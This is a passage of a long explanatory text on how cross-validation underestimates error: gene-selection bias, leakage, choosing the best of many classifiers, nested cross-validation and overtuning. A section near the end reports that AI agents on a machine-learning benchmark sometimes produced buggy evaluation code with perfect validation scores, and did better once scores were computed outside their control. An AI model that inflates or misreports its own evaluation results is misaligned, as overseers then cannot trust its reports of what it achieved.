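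The simulation then used a weaker penalty for the neural network and deeper trees for the random forest, which made both less stable. Every test except the hold-out test now gave false positives more than 5% of the time, but intervals for each learner's error remained accurate. The effect of instability depends on how large it is relative to the ordinary variation in losses between cases. A single model's losses vary a lot, but the differences between two similar models' losses vary much less, so instability that has little effect on an interval for one model's error can still make a comparison unreliable. For two unstable learners with similar errors, a separate test set is the safer basis for a claim that one is better.

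### Recent estimates for the fitted model

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 return to the error of one particular model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* fits a model on a training set, scores it on a separate test set, and doesn't refit it. The test score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of that model's error, while the average score over many other random splits is more precise but describes other models. The paper's simpler estimator is a weighted average of the two. The test score's weight is inversely proportional to its sampling variance, and the other weight is inversely proportional to the estimated variance in true error among models trained on different splits.

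For example, suppose a model has a test error of 30% with a standard error of 4 points, the average test error over other splits is 25%, and the models' true errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The weights on 30% and 25% are then in the ratio 1 to 4, so the combined estimate is 26%.

The paper tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, using 80 records to train a random forest, 220 to test it and about 17,000 held in reserve to measure the true error. The average error of the estimate was 2,050 for the test score, 2,040 for the average over splits, 1,940 for the combination and 1,925 for a fuller Bayesian version. These gains are small relative to the true mean squared error of 17,665. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time on these data, but as little as 85% of the time in a simulation with the AUC as the score.

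*Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* studies logistic regression when the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. With normally distributed predictors, the bias from k-fold cross-validation's smaller training sets persists however large the dataset, as it does in least squares. Standard bootstrap corrections can also leave a bias that doesn't shrink, and the coverage of one common bootstrap interval can fall to zero as the dataset grows, because the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value. The proposed method adjusts the fitted model's scores with a single number calculated from the original fit and needs no resampling. This doesn't contradict the independence result for least squares, because an estimate can converge to the fitted model's error, which itself settles down in large samples, without tracking that error's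 small fluctuations.

Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, found a case in which the difference between the k models and the final one matters a great deal. The classifier has a single feature and picks the cut-off that minimises a weighted sum of the error rates for the two classes. In simulations with 100 cases per class, ten-fold cross-validation estimated the fitted classifier's error rate in each class less accurately than training error did. Huang presents this as the first demonstration that k-fold cross-validation can do worse than training error, although Iyengar and colleagues had published their nearest-neighbour examples in 2024.

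Small shifts in the cut-off change the error rate for each class much more than the weighted total. In Huang's example, the feature has a mean of 0 in the first class and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and errors on the second class count three times as much. The best cut-off is −0.60, where the error rates are 72.5% for the first class and 5.5% for the second. Raising it by 0.1 changes them to 69.1% and 6.7%, but the weighted total rises by only 0.04 percentage points because it is near its minimum. The models fitted during cross-validation have slightly different cut-offs from the final classifier, so their average total error is close to its total error, but the separate error rates can differ substantially.

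Huang's remedy starts from training error, which at least uses the final cut-off. It uses the models fitted during cross-validation to estimate how much training error understates error on unseen data, adjusts that estimate for the larger size of the full dataset, and adds it to the training error.

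## Choosing genes before splitting the data

The errors described so far arise even when the analyst runs cross-validation correctly, but mistakes in the procedure can cause much larger ones. One common mistake is to select the model's features using the whole dataset and only then divide the data into folds. Every model then uses features chosen partly from the labels of its own test cases.

Many cancer researchers made this mistake in the early 2000s. Their data came from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. They typically had only 10 to 100 samples per study, so they looked for a small set of genes that could tell one type of tissue from another. Some reported that tiny sets could do this with almost no errors.

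Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined several of these results. Xiong and colleagues had reported at least 90% accuracy with two or three genes. Guyon and colleagues had found two genes that separated two types of leukaemia with no leave-one-out errors. Both groups had used all the samples to choose the genes, so even when Xiong's group tested its classifier on 200 random splits of the data, every test sample had already been used in choosing the genes.

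### Colon and leukaemia samples

Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two public datasets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) and 2,000 genes. The other had 72 leukaemia samples (47 of one type and 25 of another) and 7,129 genes.

Their main classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each gene a weight, chosen to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. They chose genes by recursive feature elimination, the method Guyon's group had used. It fits the classifier to all the genes, discards those with the smallest weights, and repeats this with the remaining genes until only a few are left.

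To find the true error, Ambroise and McLachlan split each dataset at random 50 times. Each colon split had 31 samples for training and 31 for testing, and each leukaemia split had 38 and 34. They used only the training samples to choose genes and fit the classifier. They also computed two cross-validated estimates from the same training samples. The internal estimate was a leave-one-out error with the genes already chosen. For the external estimate, they used ten-fold cross-validation and chose the genes again for each fold.

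On the colon data, the average test error never fell below 17.5%, whatever the number of genes. The external estimate had little bias on either dataset, while the internal one was clearly too low. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the analysis on all the samples, they put the bias of the internal estimate at 10 to 15 percentage points on the colon data and 2 to 3 points on the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate.

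They also tried Fisher's linear discriminant, the classifier that Xiong's group had used, and added genes one at a time. With three genes, the internal error was 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data, the same rates that Xiong's group had reported. The external estimates were about 15% and 5%. These may still be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan had first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes, to save computing time. They acknowledged this bias but expected it to be small.

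Choosing genes did little to improve accuracy. The support vector machine's external error stayed roughly constant as genes were removed, then rose sharply once fewer than about 64 remained.

The colon data also contain six samples whose labels are in doubt. Leaving these samples out almost eliminated the estimated selection bias. Ambroise and McLachlan didn't find this reassuring, since any classifier will do well once the hard-to-classify samples are gone.

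### The check with shuffled labels

With real labels, it is hard to tell how much of a low error is genuine. Ambroise and McLachlan therefore randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples, which destroys any connection between genes and labels, and reran the whole analysis. They did this 20 times and averaged the results.

The training error was zero. The internal leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and below 10% with eight. The external ten-fold error was between 40% and 45%.

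The external figure is about right. It is below 50% because 40 of the 62 labels are "tumour", so a classifier that has learned nothing will still do slightly better than a coin flip if it predicts "tumour" more often than "normal". A classifier that ignores the genes has an error of 45% if it predicts "tumour" for two thirds of the samples, and 40% if it does so for five sixths.

A rough calculation shows how eight useless genes can look so good. Suppose the 2,000 genes are normally distributed and independent of each other and the labels. With 62 samples, the correlation between a gene and the labels then has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The eight strongest correlations will typically be between 0.36 and 0.44, ignoring sign. Each of these genes separates the classes only weakly, but a linear rule combining all eight misclassifies just one sample in ten or so. Real genes are correlated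 and recursive elimination doesn't assess each one separately, so this result matches the observed figure only approximately.

Leaving a sample out at this stage doesn't remove the problem, because the eight genes were chosen as the best match to the labels of all 62 samples, including that one. A model fitted to the other 61 therefore tends to predict the left-out sample's label correctly.

*Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias* reports a similar check, in which recursive elimination on the colon data reached an internal error of zero with eight genes when the labels were real and with 14 when they were random. An internal error of zero is therefore almost no evidence that the genes are related to cancer.

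### The wrong and the right procedure

The two procedures contain the same operations in a different order. For ten-fold cross-validation of an eight-gene classifier on the colon data, they are:

| Step | Wrong (internal) | Right (external) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the best eight of the 2,000 genes using all 62 samples. | Divide the 62 samples into ten folds. |
| 2 | Divide the 62 samples into ten folds. | Set one fold aside. |
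| 3 | Set one fold aside. | Choose the best eight of the 2,000 genes using only the other nine folds. |
| 4 | Fit the classifier to the other nine folds, using the eight genes from step 1. | Fit the classifier to the same nine folds, using the eight genes from step 3. |
| 5 | Score it on the fold set aside. | Score it on the fold set aside. |
| 6 | Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each fold and average the losses. | Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each fold and average the losses. |

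McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, give the difference as a formula. Let S(D) be the set of genes that the selection method picks from data D, and let f₋ⱼ be the classifier fitted without fold j. The loss for sample i in fold j is then

internal: L( f₋ⱼ(xᵢ; S(all data)), yᵢ )

external: L( f₋ⱼ(xᵢ; S(data without fold j)), yᵢ )

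The general rule is to repeat every step that learns from the data inside each fold. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing*, quote a textbook's statement that cross-validation "must be applied to the entire sequence of modeling steps". Steps that learn nothing from the data can come before the split, such as converting units, taking logarithms, or restricting the analysis to a list of genes from an earlier study of different patients.

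The right procedure usually picks different genes in each fold, sometimes with only a few in common. This variation is acceptable because the external estimate describes the whole procedure of choosing genes and fitting a classifier, not one particular list of genes. Applying that procedure to all 62 samples produces the final classifier. McLachlan and colleagues suggest that genes that recur across folds may be worth studying as markers of the disease.

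A separate test set does not prevent an overly optimistic error estimate if its samples were also used to choose the genes. McLachlan and colleagues describe this as a common mistake in microarray studies that often leads to claims of almost zero error from a few genes.

### A breast cancer signature

McLachlan and colleagues applied both procedures to a well-known study of 78 breast cancer patients. The cancer had spread within five years in 34 of them, and the task was to predict which ones from 5,422 genes. They again used a support vector machine with recursive elimination, roughly halving the number of genes at each step. These are some of the ten-fold error rates:

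| Genes kept | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 29% |
| 64 | 10% | 33% |
| 512 | 15% | 31% |
| 5,422 | 37% | 37% |

The two estimates agree in the last row because keeping every gene involves no selection. Always predicting that the cancer will not spread would give an error of 44%.

Eight genes tied for the lowest external error, so an analyst would probably keep eight. But the choice of how many genes to keep also depends on the data. When McLachlan and colleagues repeated that choice inside each fold too, the estimated error rose from 29% to 37%, the same as with all 5,422 genes.

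The original study had selected 70 genes as a prognostic signature. With all 70 genes, McLachlan and colleagues estimated an error of 23% when they treated the list as given and 32% when they chose a new top 70 in each fold. They could correct for the selection only because they also had data on the other genes.

Later work found the same bias with other selection methods. *The feature selection bias problem in relation to high-dimensional gene data* compared four methods on seven datasets. In all 28 experiments, accuracy was 2.6 to 41.67 percentage points higher on the data used to choose the genes than on data kept out of that choice. In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* called the bias well known but noted that a fairly large number of publications still had it.

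### Other kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists choosing features on the full dataset as one of eight types of leakage. It defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. A model can exploit this relationship in the test data, but the relationship won't be there when someone uses the model in practice.

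Analysts often rescale features, fill in missing values or replace categories with numbers before fitting a model, and each of these preprocessing steps may leak information from the test cases. Some methods fill in missing values by predicting them from all the other columns. If those columns include the outcome, the filled-in features will contain information about what the model is supposed to predict.

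Duplicate cases cause leakage when the model is tested on a case it has already seen in training. Duplicates may already be in the source data, or the analyst may create them. For example, analysts sometimes balance the data by copying cases from a rare class, which is called oversampling. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. The same problem occurs when a language model's training text contains the test questions.

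Some features encode the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model for predicting high blood pressure that used whether the patient was taking blood pressure drugs as a feature. Repeating every step inside each fold doesn't fix this, because the feature reveals the outcome in both the training and test folds. Finding such a feature requires someone who knows what each column means and when it was recorded.

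Error estimates can also mislead when the labels were calculated from the features. A follow-up to the breast cancer study classified 295 patients as having a good or poor prognosis using a gene-based rule rather than their actual outcomes. McLachlan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels, and even with external cross-validation its error was as low as 14%. For the 240 patients whose outcomes were known, the lowest error in predicting those outcomes was 26%. The cross-validation was done correctly both times, but the 14% mostly measures how well one gene-based rule can reproduce the results of another.

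The remaining types in the taxonomy include having no test set and using test data that don't match the scientific claim, for instance because they come from the same patients as the training data or from an earlier period.

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews that had found leakage in particular fields. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. Nine of the 41 reviews report feature selection on training and test data together. One of the nine, published 20 years after Ambroise and McLachlan's article, examined 41 genomics papers and found problems in 23.

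Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total of 648 as a lower bound. Most of the reviews examined only the text of each paper, and many mistakes are visible only in the code. The total also doesn't show what share of all studies have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan didn't sample the literature systematically.

The list also doesn't show how much each mistake matters. To measure the effect of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantively better.

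### How much each kind inflates the score

Two studies from 2026 introduced leaks on purpose and measured the effect on AUC in yes-or-no prediction tasks. Both ran a leaky analysis and a clean one on the same data splits, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the leak added.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 public datasets, with a median of about 1,900 cases and 18 features. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used only eight datasets but controlled each leak more closely. Combining the eight datasets with five kinds of leakage, three learners and five random splits gave 600 paired comparisons.

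The table gives the average increase in AUC, in percentage points. A dash means that the study has no comparable figure.

| What the analyst did with the test data | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Used it to rescale features | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Used it to fill in missing values with medians | – | −0.11 |
| Used it to combine features by principal components | +0.1 | – |
| Used it to select features | +0.1 or +1.8 | +1.93 |
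| Used its labels to encode categories | +2.1 | +2.42 |
| Copied some of it into the training data | +1.3 to +2.6 | +1.52 |

The two studies agree closely, although their averages depend on how strong a leak each author chose to create. For example, Sharma copied 20% of the test cases into the training data, while Roth's figures are for 10%.

Roth found that selecting features before splitting the data had a negligible effect across 72 datasets with fewer features than cases. Across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, the effect averaged 1.8 points and reached 10 points where there were about as many features as cases. Roth presents this as confirmation of the finding by Ambroise and McLachlan, whose data had far more features per case. Their colon dataset has 32 genes per sample, over 300 times the cutoff for Roth's second group, so the 1.8-point average is a poor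 guide to the effect on gene data.

Sharma tested feature selection by adding 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset and keeping the 25 columns most strongly related to the label. The leak added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but only 0.7 for random forests, perhaps because forests can ignore many of the useless features. Duplicates added 2.6 points for forests but only 0.7 for logistic regression. Roth also found that duplicates helped single decision trees and nearest neighbours most, since both can memorise individual cases.

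The category encoding in both studies, called target encoding, replaces each category with the average outcome of its cases. If the analyst computes the averages before splitting, a test case's own label becomes part of one of its features. In a category with c cases, that label makes up roughly 1/c of the average. In Sharma's check with random categories unrelated to the outcome, the leak added 5.9 points when categories had about two cases each, 2.9 points with five and 0.6 with fifty. Postcodes, product codes and other features with many rare categories are therefore the riskiest to encode this way.

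Roth measured two more leaks with large effects. Oversampling before splitting added 25 points in samples of 50 cases and 7 points in samples of 2,000. Choosing the best of ten models by test score added 4 points, but part of this was a real difference between models, because the clean analysis used for comparison picked one at random.

Both studies were limited to tabular data and mostly treated the cases as independent. Deliberately introduced leaks may also differ from the ones that occur in practice. Several of Sharma's datasets were so easy that the AUC was above 0.98 even without leakage, which left little room for leakage to raise it.

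### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

Rescaling features on the full dataset was nearly harmless in both studies. Filling in missing values with medians, removing outliers and combining features by principal components did little harm either. Roth found that rescaling added only about half a point to the score, even in samples of 50 cases. Roth also combined rescaling, encoding and principal components in one leaky pipeline, which scored 0.7 points lower than the clean one.

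These steps don't use the labels, and each test case has little influence on a mean or median over hundreds of cases. Rescaling can't affect some learners' predictions. A decision tree depends only on the order of a feature's values, which rescaling leaves unchanged, and ordinary least squares makes the same predictions in any units. Sharma therefore included random forests in the rescaling test as a control that should show no effect.

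But Moscovich and Rosset show that steps that ignore the labels can still bias the estimate substantially, in either direction. They dispute a textbook example in which an analyst is allowed to keep the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 samples before starting cross-validation. The test cases help to set the transformation, so once transformed, they no longer have the same distribution as new cases transformed later. The size and direction of the bias depend on the data, the transformation, the learner and the sizes of the training and test sets, so the small effects in the 2026 studies may not carry over to a new problem.

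Doing these steps correctly takes little extra work. In scikit-learn, an analyst can put the preprocessing, feature selection and model into a single pipeline, and cross-validation refits all of them in every fold. A pipeline won't remove duplicate cases or a feature that encodes the outcome, so the analyst has to look for those before splitting the data.

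## Trying 124 classifiers on shuffled labels

An analyst who repeats every step inside each fold can still report an error that is too low by cross-validating several classifiers and publishing the lowest error. Each estimate is sound on its own, but the lowest is usually lowest partly by chance.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured how large this effect can be. They imitated a statistician who tries all the usual methods on a gene dataset and presents only the best result. They created 124 variants by combining ten methods, including nearest neighbours, random forests and support vector machines, with different numbers of genes, three ways of ranking the genes and a few other settings. They used two datasets, the 62 colon samples that Ambroise and McLachlan had reanalysed and a set of 102 prostate samples, 52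 of them cancerous, with 5,908 genes.

Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the labels of each dataset 20 times, so that the genes had no connection with the labels, and ran five-fold cross-validation on all 124 variants each time. The median error over all variants and shuffles was 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. But the median of the lowest error from each shuffle was 31% for colon and 41% for prostate.

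Since 40 of the 62 colon samples are tumours, a rule that calls every sample a tumour is wrong 35% of the time. No rule has a lower true error on shuffled labels, so the winner's estimated error of 31% is at least 4 percentage points too low. The prostate classes are almost equal in size, so the lowest possible true error is 49%, and the winner's estimate of 41% is at least 8 points too low.

With the real labels, errors ranged from 11% to over 35% on the colon data. The best variant was shrunken centroids, which pulls the class averages towards each other and then assigns each sample to the class with the nearest average. On the prostate data, the same method had an error of 21%, while others had errors as low as 6%. It therefore makes sense to try several methods, but the best one's score is not a fair estimate of its error.

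### Tuning and the choice of method

The analyst searches by tuning each method's settings and by choosing between methods. The table shows median errors on the shuffled labels. "Typical" is the median over all the variants in a row, and "lowest" is the error an analyst would report after picking the best variant.

| Candidates | Variants | Colon, typical | Colon, lowest | Prostate, typical | Prostate, lowest |
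|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 4 | 42% | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| Nearest neighbours | 45 | 45% | 33% | 52% | 43% |
| Ten methods, gene selection fixed | 16 | – | 34% | – | 46% |
| Everything | 124 | 43% | 31% | 52% | 41% |

Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that the choice of method causes a large part of the bias and that tuning adds only moderately. On the colon data, picking the best of the 16 variants with fixed gene selection lowers the error by 9 percentage points from the overall median of 43%, and picking the best of all 124 lowers it by 3 more. On the prostate data, the two reductions are 6 and 5 points.

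But tuning nearest neighbours, without trying any other method, lowers the error by 12 points on the colon data and 9 on the prostate data. The effects of tuning and of trying other methods overlap because either can produce a low error by chance, so whichever one the analyst counts second seems to add little.

Part of the 9 points on the colon data also comes from a real difference between methods. Shrunken centroids and the support vector machine had median errors of 36% and 37% with only one variant each. They probably labelled nearly every sample a tumour, which is the best possible rule when the labels are shuffled.

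### The expected score of the winner

Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error of 50%, and each has an independent score based on 100 cases. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's expected score is

50% − 1.87 × 5 points = 40.7%

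The expected winning score would be 47% with two classifiers, 37% with 124, and 34% with 1,000. Most of the drop comes from the first few dozen classifiers.

Larger test sets shrink the effect because they make each score less noisy. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the best of 20 classifiers has an expected score of 47%.

Correlation between the candidates also shrinks the gap. When classifiers make nearly the same predictions, chance raises or lowers their scores together, which doesn't help one beat another. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 9.3 points to 2.9, about as much as having ten times as many cases would. This may be why the four random forests in the table gained only 2 points.

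If 124 independent classifiers were tested on 102 cases with shuffled labels, the lowest error rate would be about 13 points below the typical one. On the prostate data the gap was 11 points, even though many of the classifiers differed only in how they chose genes and so were not independent. The gap was this large partly because the methods also differed in their typical error rates, which ranged from 49% to 57%.

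Reporting only the lowest of many error estimates can hide the disadvantage of a small sample. Boulesteix and Strobl drew random subsamples of the real data, with the true labels, containing between 60% and 95% of the cases. A classifier trained on fewer cases should have a higher error, but the lowest of the 124 errors stayed at 12% to 13% for the colon data and 5% to 6% for the prostate data at every subsample size. This happened because estimates from smaller samples are noisier, so the lowest one can fall further by chance.

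### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation treats the search for the best setting as part of the fitting. An inner cross-validation chooses the setting, and an outer one scores the whole procedure on cases that had no part in the choice. With five folds at each level and 30 candidate settings, the steps are:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds and cross-validate all 30 settings on them. This takes 150 fits.
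3. Fit a model with the winning setting to all the data outside the outer fold. This takes one fit.
4. Score that model on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds and average the losses.

The total is 5 × (5 × 30 + 1) = 755 fits. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same 30 settings takes 150.

The result estimates the average error of the procedure "try these 30 settings and keep the best" when it is run on 80% of the data. The procedure may select a different setting in each of the five outer folds, and none of these is the final choice. To choose the setting and train the final model, the analyst runs steps 2 and 3 once more on the full dataset, which takes another 151 fits.

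Nesting also corrects only for the choices made inside it. An analyst who computes nested error estimates for ten methods and reports only the lowest will again tend to understate the error. Including the choice of method in the inner search would solve this in principle. Boulesteix and Strobl thought this would take too much computation for methods that need tuning of their own, and wanted more research before recommending it as a standard solution. For tuning, Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix developed an alternative that takes a weighted mean of the errors at the different settings. They describe it as a smooth version of nested cross-validation and suggest using such corrections for the choice of method as well.

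For studies with at least about 150 cases, Boulesteix and Strobl recommend setting some aside until the analyst has picked the final classifier. For smaller studies, they suggest reporting the best classifier's error beside the median of the lowest errors on shuffled labels. Reported this way, the genes in the colon data would have reduced the error "from 31% to 11%". This comparison accounts for the number of variants tried, so it is good evidence that the genes carry information. But the best classifier's true error is still unknown, because the 11% is the lowest of 124 scores.

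### Tuned scores and true errors

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested nested cross-validation on simulated data, where they could measure the true error. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 genes that did not differ between the classes. They tuned a classifier on each dataset by cross-validation, then applied it to 20,000 new samples, on which its error averaged 50%.

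The cross-validated error of the best-scoring parameter values averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which have one parameter to tune, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which had two. The error was below 30% in about a fifth of the datasets, so a researcher could have reported over 70% accuracy from noise.

Nested cross-validation of the shrunken centroids gave an average error of 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the cause, because more data doesn't help when the genes carry no information about the labels. A more likely cause is the leave-one-out outer loop, which biases each classifier slightly against the left-out sample's class, as in Kohavi's iris example.

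In a second simulation, ten of the genes did differ between the classes. The nested estimate of the support vector machine's error averaged 35.3%, while the true error averaged 32.0%. Varma and Simon again attribute the difference to the missing sample, but the same tilt probably contributes, because leaving out one case in 40 seldom changes the error by 3 points.

The bias is much smaller in less extreme data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 benchmark datasets with between 140 and 1,300 training cases and at most 60 features. Their classifier, a form of ridge regression that can fit curved boundaries, has two settings. They compared the results of ten-fold cross-validation when these settings were tuned once on all the data and when they were tuned separately in each fold.

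Tuning once gave a lower error than tuning in each fold on all 13 datasets. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was 1.19 points, on breast cancer data, where the errors were 26.3% and 27.5%. Cawley and Talbot point out that many of these differences are about as large as those between competitive learning algorithms. Researchers could therefore report a better algorithm when they had only tuned their own method more leniently.

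They give the example of a shortcut widely used on these benchmarks, which was to tune on the first five training sets and apply the median settings to all 100. With full tuning on every training set, three classifiers performed about equally well. When only one of them was tuned with the shortcut, it scored significantly better than the other two, although the classifier itself had not changed. On a dataset of heart patients, the shortcut lowered its error by one percentage point.

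### Choosing well with a biased score

Gavin Cawley later co-wrote a reply to the strictest version of this advice, *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018). Wainer and Cawley compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They selected an algorithm for each dataset by nested cross-validation and by "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same scores to tune the algorithms and to compare them once tuned. Flat cross-validation generally selected algorithms that were as good for practical purposes as those selected by nesting, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune.

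This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Wainer and Cawley measured how well the chosen algorithm performed, not how accurately its score estimated that performance. As in Raschka's example of three models, an error shared by all the scores doesn't change which algorithm scores highest.

For example, suppose one setting has a true error of 20% and another 22%, and each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two scores are independent, the better setting gets the lower score 64% of the time, and the lower score is on average 2.1 points below that setting's true error. If their correlation is 0.9, these figures become 87% and 0.4 points.

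For the same reason, a stable score matters more than an unbiased one when choosing between settings. Cawley and Talbot show that a biased criterion with low variance can find better settings than an unbiased one with high variance, because its lowest point moves less from sample to sample.

The choice itself can be wrong when some candidates have many more settings than others. Cawley and Talbot also fitted a more flexible version of their classifier, with a separate setting for each feature. This version can do everything the simpler one can, so with ideal tuning it would never be worse. On eight of the 13 datasets, it had a better leave-one-out score than the simpler version but a higher test error. For the heart patients, with 170 training cases and 13 features, the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

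Flat cross-validation is usually adequate for choosing among a few lightly tuned candidates. For reporting the winner's error, nested cross-validation or a fresh test set is safer unless the data are plentiful. If 30 settings each have a true error of 20% and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's estimated error is about 2.6 percentage points too low with 100 cases and 0.26 points too low with 10,000.

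### Overtuning

A long search can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and used an optimiser to tune the flexible classifier's settings to minimise its four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search, but the average true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps, as the optimiser started fitting the settings to chance features of the sample.

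Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning as the true error of the current best-scoring setting minus the lowest true error of any earlier best-scoring setting. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%. The search then finds one with 15% and later replaces it with another that scores better but has a true error of 17%. The overtuning is 2 percentage points. Dividing this by 5 points, the largest improvement over the first setting, gives a relative overtuning of 0.4. A value above 1 means that the final setting has a higher true error than the first.

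They reanalysed tuning runs from seven published studies. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning and 70% had a relative value below 0.1, but about 10% had a value above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

One of the seven studies varied the conditions systematically, and Schneider and colleagues used it to estimate what makes overtuning more likely. Compared with a single hold-out set, five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by 25%, and five repeats of it reduced them by 38%. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 reduced them by 47%. The learner mattered more, as the odds were five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a penalised linear model.

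Most remedies have drawbacks. Reserving extra data for the final choice leaves less for everything else, and Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which doing so made the chosen models worse. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly in their analysis. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes overtuning as an open problem.

A remedy that needs less computation is to score each setting on a new split. Analysts usually use the same split for every setting because this makes the comparison fairer. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested new splits in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. They searched 500 random settings for each of four learners, using 500 to 5,000 cases for tuning and 5,000 others to measure the true performance. With the AUC as the score, reshuffled hold-out sets led to models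 about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with one fit per setting instead of five.

With a fixed hold-out set, the search scores every setting on the same few cases. If those cases happen to favour a whole region of poor settings, the search settles there. Reshuffling the split for each setting makes the chance errors in neighbouring settings' scores nearly independent, so chance is likely to improve the scores of some good settings too. Reshuffling hardly affects cross-validation, which already tests every setting on all the cases. It can also do harm when the noise shifts all the scores together, because the settings are then already in nearly the right order and reshuffling disrupts it. In the experiments, it usually made results worse for small samples scored by log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

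Reshuffling is also a clear case of a more biased score leading to a better choice of model. When Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the hold-out runs that used the AUC, reshuffling widened the gap between the winning model's validation and test scores by 5.5 percentage points, but the chosen models were 0.6 points closer to the best that the search had tried.

### AI agents that choose by validation score

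AI agents now carry out this kind of search by themselves. MLE-bench, a common test of these agents, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The agent writes and runs code, trains many candidate models and submits one set of predictions. It wins a medal if its score on the hidden test set would have earned one in the original competition. *MARS* (2026) describes one such agent, which aims for the best test score but can only optimise a validation score.

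*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that repeatedly modify their best solutions. The best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts on a smaller version of the benchmark. The follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), reported that picking each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap somewhat overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, because the best of many test scores is also partly luck, and the same model would tend to do less well on a second test set.

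The follow-up used 30 of the 75 competitions and measured the share of human entries that the agents would have beaten. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, this share was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so the extra two days did not help. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the splits in advance, hid the validation labels and computed the scores outside the agents' control. They used one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth only to pick the final model. The share rose to 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Choosing the final model by its test score would have added only about 4 points.

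Choosing the final model with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the untouched tenth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits, caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. They add that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

We can't tell from the comparison how much of the noise came from lucky splits, because the new procedure changed several things at once. Some of the agents' evaluation code had bugs that produced perfect validation scores, and a search that picks the highest score will keep the broken model whichever split it uses. Lucky splits cause the same selection effect as in the 124 classifiers, because an agent that tries hundreds of models, each on a different split, will tend to keep one whose split was easy.

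More recent agents still gain from longer searches. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of all 75 competitions with a 48-hour limit.

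## Mapping forest biomass from clustered plots

Repeating every modelling step inside each fold doesn't help if the training folds contain near-copies of the test cases. This can happen when the data include several samples from one patient, neighbouring patches of forest, or a share's prices on successive days. The cross-validated error is then too low if the finished model has to predict for cases with no near-copies in its training data.

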